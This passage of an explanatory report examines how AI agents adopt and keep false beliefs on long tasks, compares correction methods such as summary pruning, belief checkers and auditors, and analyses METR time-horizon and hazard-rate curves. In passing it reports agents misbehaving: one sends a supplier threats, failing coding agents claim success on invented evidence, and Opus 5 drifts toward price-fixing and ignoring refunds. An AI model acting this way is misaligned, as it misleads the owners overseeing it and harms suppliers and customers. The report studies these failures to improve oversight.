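Recording sources was most often the direct fix because it keeps an agent from storing made-up facts. For example, an agent can't store an invented delivery date if it has to say which email the date came from.

Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining 4, the fault had already spread to information shared with other agents. But Wang and colleagues count only one run in which saved copies could have reached the fault, presumably because a copy doesn't reveal that anything has gone wrong. Restoring helps only after someone has noticed the error and worked out when it began. It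 also wouldn't have changed the account name back for the agent that renamed its account.

These figures are judgements made in hindsight, and nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Zhao and colleagues tested something close to the independent judge. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of each of 600 coding runs and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. Its yes answers were correct 82% of the time, but it identified at most 29% of the unrecoverable runs and flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. The table's figure of 70 runs is therefore probably optimistic for a judge that works while the agent is running.

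When the judge knew what the task required, its detection rate rose from 15% to 32% for false premises and from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements. A reviewer who sees only the shop agent's activity might think an order for 120 eggs is normal, but would question it if they also knew that the café has no stove.

The best remedy may depend on the task. In Song and Cai's experiments, retail agents did best with stronger verification or with no intervention, whereas agents doing household tasks did best with more exploration or more use of memory.

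### How often agents recover

A sample of only failures can't show how often agents recover, because it leaves out runs in which the agent noticed its mistake and finished the job. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore contrary evidence. The Wang sample has other limits. None of the 95 failures changed a system outside the test environment. The 29 longest-running cases all came from one system, and in more than half of them the surrounding software produced the final answer after a content filter stopped the coordinating agent.

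In the coding study, the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs, or about 433 runs. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts. Another 1,184 runs failed, so only about 27% of the runs in which something went wrong ended in success. Some of the errors in the successful runs may have been minor.

In 26% of failed coding runs, the agent claimed success based on evidence it had made up, usually starting at or after the point of no return. An agent's own report that the stock is in order is therefore least reliable when a run is failing, which is when the owner most needs it to be accurate.

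In ALFWorld, Song and Cai found that agents left a wrong belief state with probability 0.97, but also left a successful one with probability 0.82. If these were per-step probabilities and an agent could only be right or wrong, it would be right about 54% of the time in the long run. Agents that change their beliefs quickly aren't necessarily learning from evidence. The 0.97 probability is also hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' estimate that nearly half of ALFWorld failures involve repeated mistakes, although that estimate covers only failed runs.

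### Have current models improved?

In Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine tests of early 2025, every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a single human player, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before its delivery had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then sent the supplier daily threats, eventually allowing one second to comply, and never checked the storeroom again.

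Agents could recover, but rarely did. Early in one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date of the delivery email, which had been in its inbox the whole time, that the goods must have arrived after its attempt to restock. It then started selling again.

Running out of memory doesn't explain most of these breakdowns. Across nine models, the date when sales stopped was almost unrelated to the date when the context window filled up, with a correlation of 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. A lost record may still explain a particular mistake, such as Mona's repeated café orders.

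Newer models last much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 across five runs, starting from $500. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where three models compete, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), but competition affects the results, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Andon Labs estimates that a strong strategy would make about $63,000.

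The remaining gap to $63,000 doesn't measure wrong beliefs, because a final balance also reflects prices, negotiation and luck. Some failings of newer models are clearly bad choices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes how Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved towards it. In one run, Opus 5 also reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. Other recent models still lose track of simple facts, as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash did with their stock in AutoVend.

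Nobody has published a step-by-step comparison of beliefs and true states for the strongest models of late 2026. Song and Cai don't name the models they tested, and the coding study used mostly 2025 models, which passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is much less clear whether they are better at noticing the ones they make.

### Steady growth, early arrival or correction

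The evidence better supports a pattern where errors appear early and are then either corrected or persist than one where they grow steadily. Successful agents typically notice signs of a mistake and fix it within a few steps, while failing agents adopt a false assumption early and build on it. Some agents do decline gradually. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) lists 12 coding runs and labels the failure a "cliff" in six and "erosion" in the other six. But gradual decline doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's beliefs get slightly worse at each step, as the coffee forecast did.

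The total length of a run is therefore a poor guide to when to check it. On a task with a single goal, checking the agent's main assumptions after the first few steps should prevent more wasted work than checking them near the end, if the reviewer has the requirements and looks at the environment directly. When an agent runs a shop, each delivery, new product or change of supplier gives it another chance to adopt a false belief, so the owner would need to check near the start of each new piece of work.

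## Correcting an agent's beliefs during a run

Before deciding how long an agent may run, its owner can try to make its beliefs go wrong less often or help it notice errors sooner. Several systems published in 2026 try to do this during a run, and one example is enough to compare them. On Monday a shop agent orders 40 bags of coffee on a supplier's website. The site displays "Thank you, we have received your request", but the payment fails and no order exists. The agent records that it expects the coffee on Thursday. It could discover the mistake by checking the supplier's account page, which lists every real order. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) includes safety tests for this kind of mistake, in which an agent acts on an assumed confirmation without checking the source record.

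### Summaries and fresh contexts

When an agent's history gets too long for its context window, most agent software has a model summarise it, deletes the history and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that stale and mistaken text keeps influencing the agent as long as it stays in the context, so clearing the context can help even before it is full. A fresh context also hides the agent's own earlier mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, models were less accurate when they could see their earlier mistakes.

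However, a summary can pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it. In the coffee example, it would include "40 bags ordered, due Thursday" but omit the wording of the thank-you page, the only clue that nobody had confirmed the order. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), once compaction discards something, the model never receives it again in that session. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) adds that a summary's errors can't be detected from the summary alone.

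In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote while working on AppWorld. This benchmark consists of tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as texting a friend a list of movies. Up to 68% of the entries under "open to-dos" had no source in the environment's output, compared with 3% of exact identifiers such as names and numbers. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. The environment's output did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another 3.

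In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". In the summary, this became an instruction to leave out meditation, and the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

Their remedy adds a step after each compaction:

1. Split the summary into separate entries.
2. Retrieve the passages of the environment's output that seem relevant to them.
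3. Ask a separate judge model how likely it is that each entry came from those passages or from the previous summary.
4. Delete entries that score below 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged.

On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 79% of tasks in all three attempts with its full history, 64% with ordinary summaries and 73% with pruned summaries. Across two benchmarks and two models, pruning raised the share solved in all three attempts by 2 to 9 percentage points, and the judge cost less than $0.002 per task. When the same model wrote and judged the summary, results were worse than with no pruning in three of the four settings.

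The judge checks whether an entry has a source, not whether it is true. Entries with a source were correct 92% of the time and entries without one 91%, so pruning also removes many correct entries. Pruning would keep the coffee entry because the thank-you page is a source. It would probably delete the entry if the agent had only planned the order and the summary had recorded it as placed.

The gains may also be smaller for stronger agents. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested frontier agents on long tasks and found no strategy that consistently beat ordinary self-summarisation, even when the full earlier context remained available in a file.

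### Writing the belief down and checking it

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, replace the growing history with a written belief state. Their system, PoS (Progression of States), keeps a list of the relevant objects, their conditions and how they are related, with a source and a confidence level for each condition and relation. It also lists two kinds of gap: what the agent still needs to learn and what it still needs to achieve. Each step works as follows:

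1. The agent picks one gap to work on, chooses an action and sees the result.
2. It drafts an updated belief state.
3. A checker, the Belief Sentinel, looks for entries that contradict each other or the evidence.
4. The agent considers the checker's objections, revises the draft and saves it.

The table shows the percentage of cases that the model Qwen3.7-Plus solved. In LOCA-Bench the agent does office and data tasks, in RCA-100 it diagnoses software faults, and in ClinDiag it diagnoses patients. "Best rival" is the best of four other ways of managing an agent's memory.

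| Benchmark | Full history | Best rival | PoS | PoS without consistency checks | PoS without recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 73.9 | 73.1 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 44.6 | 48.2 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 31.1 | 34.0 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 44.5 | 42.4 |

PoS also came first on every benchmark with two stronger models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Its lead over the best rival shrank to about 2 points on ALFWorld but stayed near 10 on RCA-100.

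On LOCA-Bench, using a written belief without consistency checks worked barely better than using the full history with Qwen3.7-Plus and slightly worse with the other two models. So for tasks that change many files and records, most of the benefit seems to come from checking the belief. On RCA-100, writing the belief down helped even without the checks.

On RCA-100, PoS used 5.06 times as many tokens as an agent with its full history. The checker accounted for nearly half of PoS's tokens.

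In the coffee example, the checker compares "coffee ordered" with the thank-you page. It might detect that the page confirms a request, not an order. But the checker runs on the same model as the agent, so it could easily misread the page in the same way. If it does, PoS saves the false belief on Monday.

### Getting out of a false belief

On Thursday no coffee arrives. The agent may conclude that the delivery is late and look in the storeroom again and again. Luo and colleagues call this belief trapping: the agent keeps acting without getting closer to its goal. PoS watches for it over the last eight updates, using a health score

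$$H = 1 - P \max(S, R).$$

$P$ is the share of gaps that have stayed open throughout, for whichever kind of gap has the higher share. $S$ is the share of updates without progress, and $R$ measures how often the part of the belief about the current gap repeats. PoS steps in when $H$ is 0.25 or lower. If every gap has stayed open, six updates without progress out of eight are enough for it to step in. It doesn't step in just because a task is unfinished, since $H$ stays at 1 while the agent is making progress and its beliefs aren't repeating.

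PoS then identifies how the agent is stuck. Its belief may stay the same, cycle, or change in ways that don't help with the current gap. PoS tells the agent to avoid that pattern. It also tells the agent to look for evidence that distinguishes the remaining explanations if the gap is a lack of knowledge, or to bring about a relevant change if the gap is something the agent has failed to achieve.

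In one RCA-100 run, Kimi K3 could not determine whether a slow inventory service was waiting for its database or was itself overloaded. It kept searching logs that fitted both explanations. PoS intervened at step 22. After three more unhelpful actions, the agent checked processor activity, which suggested that the service was overloaded. It submitted the correct diagnosis at step 27.

The second instruction affects how the agent handles the coffee order. If PoS treats the problem as missing knowledge, the agent has to find out whether the order is late or doesn't exist, which it can do by checking the account page. If PoS treats it as a failure to get coffee, the agent may order again. That works here, but if the first order had only been late, the shop would end up with 80 bags. When both kinds of gap are equally persistent, PoS favours the failure to achieve something over missing knowledge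 in tasks that involve carrying out work, such as running a shop.

Recovery is worth the effort, since removing it lowered every score in the table. A general prompt to recover did worse than the specific instructions on all four benchmarks. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that new plans in failed runs usually changed the next action but kept the false belief.

### Keeping several explanations open

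An agent that has written down only "coffee ordered" has no alternative to turn to when the delivery fails to appear. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, keep eight weighted hypotheses at once, along with a shared record of what the agent has observed. All of it takes the form of lists of numbers that a trained network updates, so nobody can read the hypotheses directly. After each action:

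1. LAMB calculates how probable each hypothesis made the observed result.
2. It gives each hypothesis $i$ a score, $\epsilon_i = \ell_i - \bar{\ell}$, where $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of that probability and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average over all eight.
3. It updates the shared record from the action and result, and each hypothesis from those and its own score.
4. It calculates new weights and passes the hypotheses to the agent separately, without averaging them.

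The belief update from control theory shows why this should help. Suppose the agent gives a 90% chance that the order exists and 10% that it never went through, and that one real order in five arrives late. An empty storeroom on Thursday lowers the first figure to 64%, since a missing delivery is what the second hypothesis predicts. If the account page then shows no order, and it omits a real order only 2% of the time, the chance falls to about 3%. (LAMB's weights come from a learned function, so they need not follow this arithmetic exactly.)

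Ding and colleagues tested LAMB on household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (ScienceWorld), a grid world (BabyAI) and a survival game (Crafter). It runs on Qwen3-8B, a small model:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, full history | Best fine-tuned rival | LAMB | Gemini 3 Flash, full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.5 | 88.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 40.5 | 61.5 | 83.5 | 72.5 |
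| BabyAI | 81.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 86.3 |
| Crafter | 6.8 | 39.1 | 58.6 | 50.9 |

The first two rows are success rates and the last two measure progress. Gemini 3 Flash had no training on these tasks.

LAMB also read only about 4,000 tokens per task on ALFWorld, compared with 297,000 for an untuned Qwen3-8B with its full history. It never retried a failed action without fixing the cause, whereas such retries made up 20% of the actions of PABU, a rival method that keeps a text summary.

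The evidence that the hypotheses themselves help is weaker than these scores suggest. Removing them lowered ALFWorld success from 92.5% to 86%, and removing the training to predict outcomes lowered it to 88.5%. Replacing the whole structure with the same number of unstructured vectors lowered it to 46.5%, so the design as a whole matters far more than either part.

LAMB also needs a simulator that supplies the true state during training. To catch the failed coffee order, LAMB would probably need to train on simulated suppliers whose orders sometimes fail silently, because it can't later give more weight to a possibility that its beliefs never included.

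### Records that need an audit

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, take the decision about what counts as done away from the agent doing the work. Three roles, normally played by the same model, repeat a cycle of up to 25 rounds:

1. A manager, which can't touch the computer, reads the record of requirements, files and facts. It writes a contract for one subtask, including how to tell whether it is complete.
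2. An executor with a fresh context carries out the contract. The system then discards its history and keeps only a short report.
3. An auditor, also with a fresh context, inspects the result using tools that are meant only for reading. It sees the report but not the executor's reasoning.
4. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the audit supports it.

In the coffee example, the contract might require an order for 40 bags to appear in the supplier's account. The auditor checks the account on Monday, finds no order, and leaves the requirement open. This catches the error three days before the missed delivery, but only because the contract specified the right evidence. If it had required a confirmation message instead, the auditor could have accepted the thank-you page.

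With Qwen3.7-Plus, the system raised the success rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, which mixes desktop and command-line work, and from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one WeaveBench task, the ordinary agent kept returning to an unresponsive window for more than 400 steps. The audited version recorded the missing evidence as an open requirement, and later executors collected it.

On OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks, the success rate rose from 2.8% to 8.3%, and on 34 of those tasks Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.6% to 35.3%. These two comparisons are harder to interpret than the others because only the new system could use the command line. All the comparisons are between the whole system and a baseline without it, so they don't show how much the auditor contributes.

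The system used 2.3 times as many tokens as the baseline on WeaveBench but 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench. The auditor accounted for 19% to 38% of the tokens. On 17 game tasks, the system tripled Qwen's token use but cut Opus 4.7's by a third, probably because the stronger model needed fewer repeat attempts.

Auditing works best when progress produces something to inspect, such as a file or an order, which an unfinished diagnosis doesn't produce. When Luo and colleagues compared the auditing system with PoS, it scored slightly lower than using the full history on both diagnosis benchmarks with GLM-5.3.

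### How independent the checker is

A checker can repeat an agent's error if it shares the agent's context, model, evidence or interpretation of the task. Shared context is the easiest of these to avoid. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for writing mathematical proofs, found that a model tended to accept its own arguments when it wrote and checked a proof in the same session. Checking in a separate call removed the shared context, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs.

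Using a stronger model as the checker doesn't prevent every mistake either. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) replaced a checking model with a stronger one on tasks where the first was known to have made errors. The stronger model was better at finding evidence, but both models approved a database repair by comparing it with the database the agent had repaired.

For the coffee order, the source of the evidence matters more than the choice of model. The agent's own model would find the problem if it opened the account page, but a different model would have no reason to doubt the order if it read only the agent's notes. More generally, *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) concludes from earlier research that self-correction doesn't reliably improve reasoning without outside evidence.

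*Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested a similar situation, in which a tool could report success even though the requested change hadn't happened. Checking the actual state lowered the paper's pooled score for wrong final claims by 0.28 across 144 matched pairs of runs. The check made no difference for a GPT model that was already cautious about claiming success.

A fixed rule avoids the model's biases. Software could refuse to record any order without an order number, which would catch the failed coffee order at once. However, as *VReAct* (2026) notes, such a rule misses any error it doesn't describe. It would accept a mistaken order for 400 bags as long as the order had a number. *VReAct* also makes the checker's verdict binding, so the agent can't continue after a rejection. In PoS the agent decides what to do about an objection, and it may dismiss a correct one.

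### Errors these methods miss

None of these methods supplies knowledge or skill that the model lacks. In ClinDiag, the agent made many wrong diagnoses even with the right information, because it didn't know enough medicine to interpret it. On the LOCA-Bench tasks that require using tools in sequence, PoS succeeded at most 41% of the time, whichever model it used.

A mistaken goal is harder to detect, because every check measures progress towards it. Suppose the owner wanted 40 bags a month and the agent understood 40 a week. The account page shows four orders, the storeroom holds four deliveries, and every audit passes. Ma and colleagues observed the same problem on Terminal-Bench, where a misread contract could lead to a "confidently verified wrong answer". Success on its data-science tasks fell from 79% to 67%, a difference of only three runs in 24. Keeping the owner's exact words in the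 agent's context helps, since 15 of the 29 failures that Min and Chen traced to summaries occurred because the summary changed the task's meaning. If those words are ambiguous, the agent has to ask the owner what they mean.

The methods also fail when the environment gives no informative feedback. If the supplier takes orders only by voicemail and never replies, the agent will hear nothing until Thursday whether or not it placed the order. Until then, LAMB's scores are all zero and the auditor has nothing to open. PoS may detect that the agent is stuck, but no available observation would settle whether the order was placed. LongHorizon-Harness at least allows for this, because its manager can mark a requirement as blocked or ask the user. Here the owner could phone the supplier, and a one-minute call would give the agent information it can't get by rereading its notes.

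## Estimating how success falls as tasks get longer

No correction method catches every error, so the shop owner also needs to know how often an agent fails at jobs of a given length. The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and introduced the 50% time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Until mid-2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR works as follows:

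1. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, because one very slow person affects it less than an ordinary average.
2. The agent attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task.

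Step 1 doesn't always work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

In a note of March 2026, METR gives the curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which is the same as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls. METR estimates $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each agent. The longest task that the agent completes with probability $p$ then has length

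$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For 80% success, the bracketed term is ¼, so an agent with $\beta = 1$ has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon.

The 80% horizon is read from a curve whose two parameters have to fit tasks of every length, so it is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) warned in January that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it usually fails. Those extra successes make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers its predictions for short tasks.

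METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 50% horizon of two hours describes how hard a task is for people, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The figure therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work unsupervised for two hours. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

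METR also doesn't count a series of separate short jobs as one long task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Running a shop for a week is partly a series of small jobs, though they share one stock record and one bank account. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on software tasks therefore hasn't shown that it can run a shop for a working week.

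### The latest results

By May 2026 the suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold at the seven-month doubling time METR first estimated in March 2025.

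Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

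One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly. A shop agent may therefore be much better at reconciling invoices, where the totals either match or don't, than at deciding whether to start selling furniture, where the result takes months to appear. A horizon measured on invoice tasks would be a poor guide to how well the agent handles decisions like the one about furniture.

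### A constant hazard rate

METR's curve describes how success falls but doesn't explain why. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025): an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. This is the earlier formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. If the agent succeeds at half of all tasks of length $h$, then

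$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

and $h$ is the agent's half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This explanation has one parameter, compared with two in METR's, and Ord judged that it fitted the data about as well. It implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that ratio, about 0.25, close enough to 0.32 given the noise.

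The human results did not fit a constant hazard rate. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate would put their success at about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. Ord pointed out in the same essay that a mixture of people with different abilities would produce the same pattern even if each had a constant hazard rate.

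### A falling hazard rate

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds a shape parameter $\kappa$ to Ord's formula:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}.$$

The hazard rate is then proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$. It is constant if $\kappa = 1$, rises if $\kappa$ is larger, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if $\kappa$ is smaller. Hamilton found that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. With $\kappa = 0.6$, the hazard rate falls by about a quarter each time the length doubles. Better models had lower hazard rates overall but not a different $\kappa$.

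These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1 and most were near 0.6.

The shape matters a lot when the required success rate is above 50%. The table compares agents that all have a 50% horizon of 8 hours. The logistic curve has $\beta = 0.73$, which makes it match the Weibull curve of shape 0.6 at both 50% and 80% success.

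| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 2.6 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes | 3% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 21 minutes | 25 seconds | 16% |
| Logistic, matched | 1.2 hours | 24 minutes | 55 seconds | 23% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 | 22 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 28% |

A lower shape gives better odds on very long tasks and worse odds on short ones. The last row uses the human shape, and its 99% horizon of 0.3 seconds is shorter than any task in METR's suite. That figure isn't a believable estimate of human reliability, and mainly shows how little we can learn about 99% reliability from a curve fitted around the 50% point.

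It's unclear from the data which curve to use. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. According to Ord, when each curve is fitted freely, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The gap in the table is much smaller because the matched curves must have the same 80% horizon. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

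METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. An agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks in a row before a tester could be 95% sure that it succeeds at more than 99% of such tasks. METR's 2025–26 suite contains fewer tasks than that in total.

### Why a falling hazard needn't mean a safer run

The hazard rate calculated from a whole set of tasks can fall even if it stays the same within every task. A falling rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If they did, an owner could worry less about a run that had already lasted several hours.

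Suppose half of a shop agent's jobs are routine reorders, with a constant hazard rate of 0.05 per hour, and half are negotiations with new suppliers, with a constant hazard rate of 0.5 per hour.

| Hours worked | Reorders with no failure yet | Negotiations with no failure yet | Average hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.275 |
| 2 | 90% | 37% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 82% | 14% | 0.11 |
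| 8 | 67% | 2% | 0.06 |

Although no job has become safer, the average hazard has dropped by more than three quarters by hour 8, because nearly all the negotiations have failed and 97% of the surviving jobs are reorders.

The lower average is still useful to an owner who can't tell which kind of job the agent is doing. Eight hours without a failure is good evidence that the job is a reorder. But the owner has to know that nothing has failed, and can't infer this from the agent still running, because the coding agents described earlier usually kept working long after their decisive error. The evidence also applies only to the current job, so the hazard returns to 0.275 when the agent starts another job of unknown kind.

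METR's data reveal even less about what happens during a run. Its results for four-hour and eight-hour tasks come from separate sets of tasks, and nobody records whether an agent is still on course four hours into an eight-hour task.

Fitting the curve more carefully can't remove the ambiguity. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) considers a model in which every task has the same pattern of hazard over time, scaled by that task's difficulty. If the curve across tasks is a Weibull with shape 0.6, the shape within each task can be any value from 0.6 upwards, including values above 1, where the hazard rises. Hamilton's fit therefore doesn't establish the conclusion Ord drew from it.

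The same holds for the logistic curve, with $\beta$ as the lower limit. The curve is therefore compatible with a constant hazard in every task if the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. In its March note, METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, so its curve easily meets this condition.

### What repeated runs and checkpoints add

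Running the same agent on the same task more than once helps to separate differences between tasks from changes during a task. Write $z$ for a task's difficulty, $k$ for the shape of the hazard within it and $s$ for a time scale, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-z(t/s)^k}$. Two independent runs both succeed with probability

$$e^{-2z(t/s)^k} = e^{-z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k},$$

which is the chance that one run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the hazard is constant, two successes on four-hour tasks are therefore as likely as one success on eight-hour tasks. If the hazard falls with a shape of 0.6, the equivalent task is 3.2 times as long, and if it rises with a shape of 2, only 1.4 times.

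Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which an agent's repeated runs on a task either all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So tasks of the same length differ widely in difficulty for an agent, as the mixture explanation requires.

When Zhao applied the method to METR's data, no model in the main analyses showed a clearly falling hazard. For 9 of the 10 leading models in METR's newer dataset, the estimate suggested a rising hazard. This result is fragile, since it held for 3 of 5 models when Zhao compared only runs from different batches, and for none of the 10 when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

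It also depends on an assumption that METR's data can't confirm, namely that the first four hours of an eight-hour task are as hard as a four-hour task. Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of simple sums, where each answer feeds into the next:

1. Generate 100 chains of 48 steps, and make a short version of each from its first 24 steps.
2. Have a small open model, Qwen3-8B, attempt each version eight times.
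3. Compare how often it gets the first 24 steps right in each version.

The model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs on the short version but only 573 of 800 on the long one. Three further experiments also found lower accuracy on the longer version. In one of them, which used another model, gpt-oss-20b, with chains of 48 and 96 steps, accuracy was 31.5 percentage points lower on the longer chain. On Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens.

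In a related test, Zhao gave the model the correct answer to step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, and its error rates returned to roughly those of a short task. Splitting a long job into pieces may help, then, if each piece starts from a verified result. These were small models without tools, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a leading agent. But the experiments show that work can get harder just because it is part of a longer task, and we can't tell this apart from a hazard that rises during the run by looking at pass rates alone.

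### How uncertain the horizons are

The largest uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite, according to METR's March note, and it often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. The note also estimates the effect of other choices on recent models:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
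| Noise in human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0–60% | About 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, similar for most others | Lower for most recent models |

The data only loosely constrain the estimated 50% horizon of an agent when that horizon is close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. Opus 4.6, the best model measured when the note appeared, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. The logistic curve allows almost no failures on very easy tasks unless its slope is shallow, so a few real failures had made the slope shallower and lengthened the estimated horizon.

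Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that shows how difficulty for AI systems changes with task length. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model predicted results on unseen tasks better than the logistic curve did. A flat stretch would also look like a falling hazard rate, because tasks there get longer without getting much harder.

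In November, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined the human times in more detail in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR's averages leave out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That estimate could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

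The speed of progress is better established than the horizon of any particular model. Errors that stretch every model's horizon by the same factor don't affect the doubling time, but they matter a lot to an owner deciding about one agent. Extrapolating the trend is also risky, because the four statistical models in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted the data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

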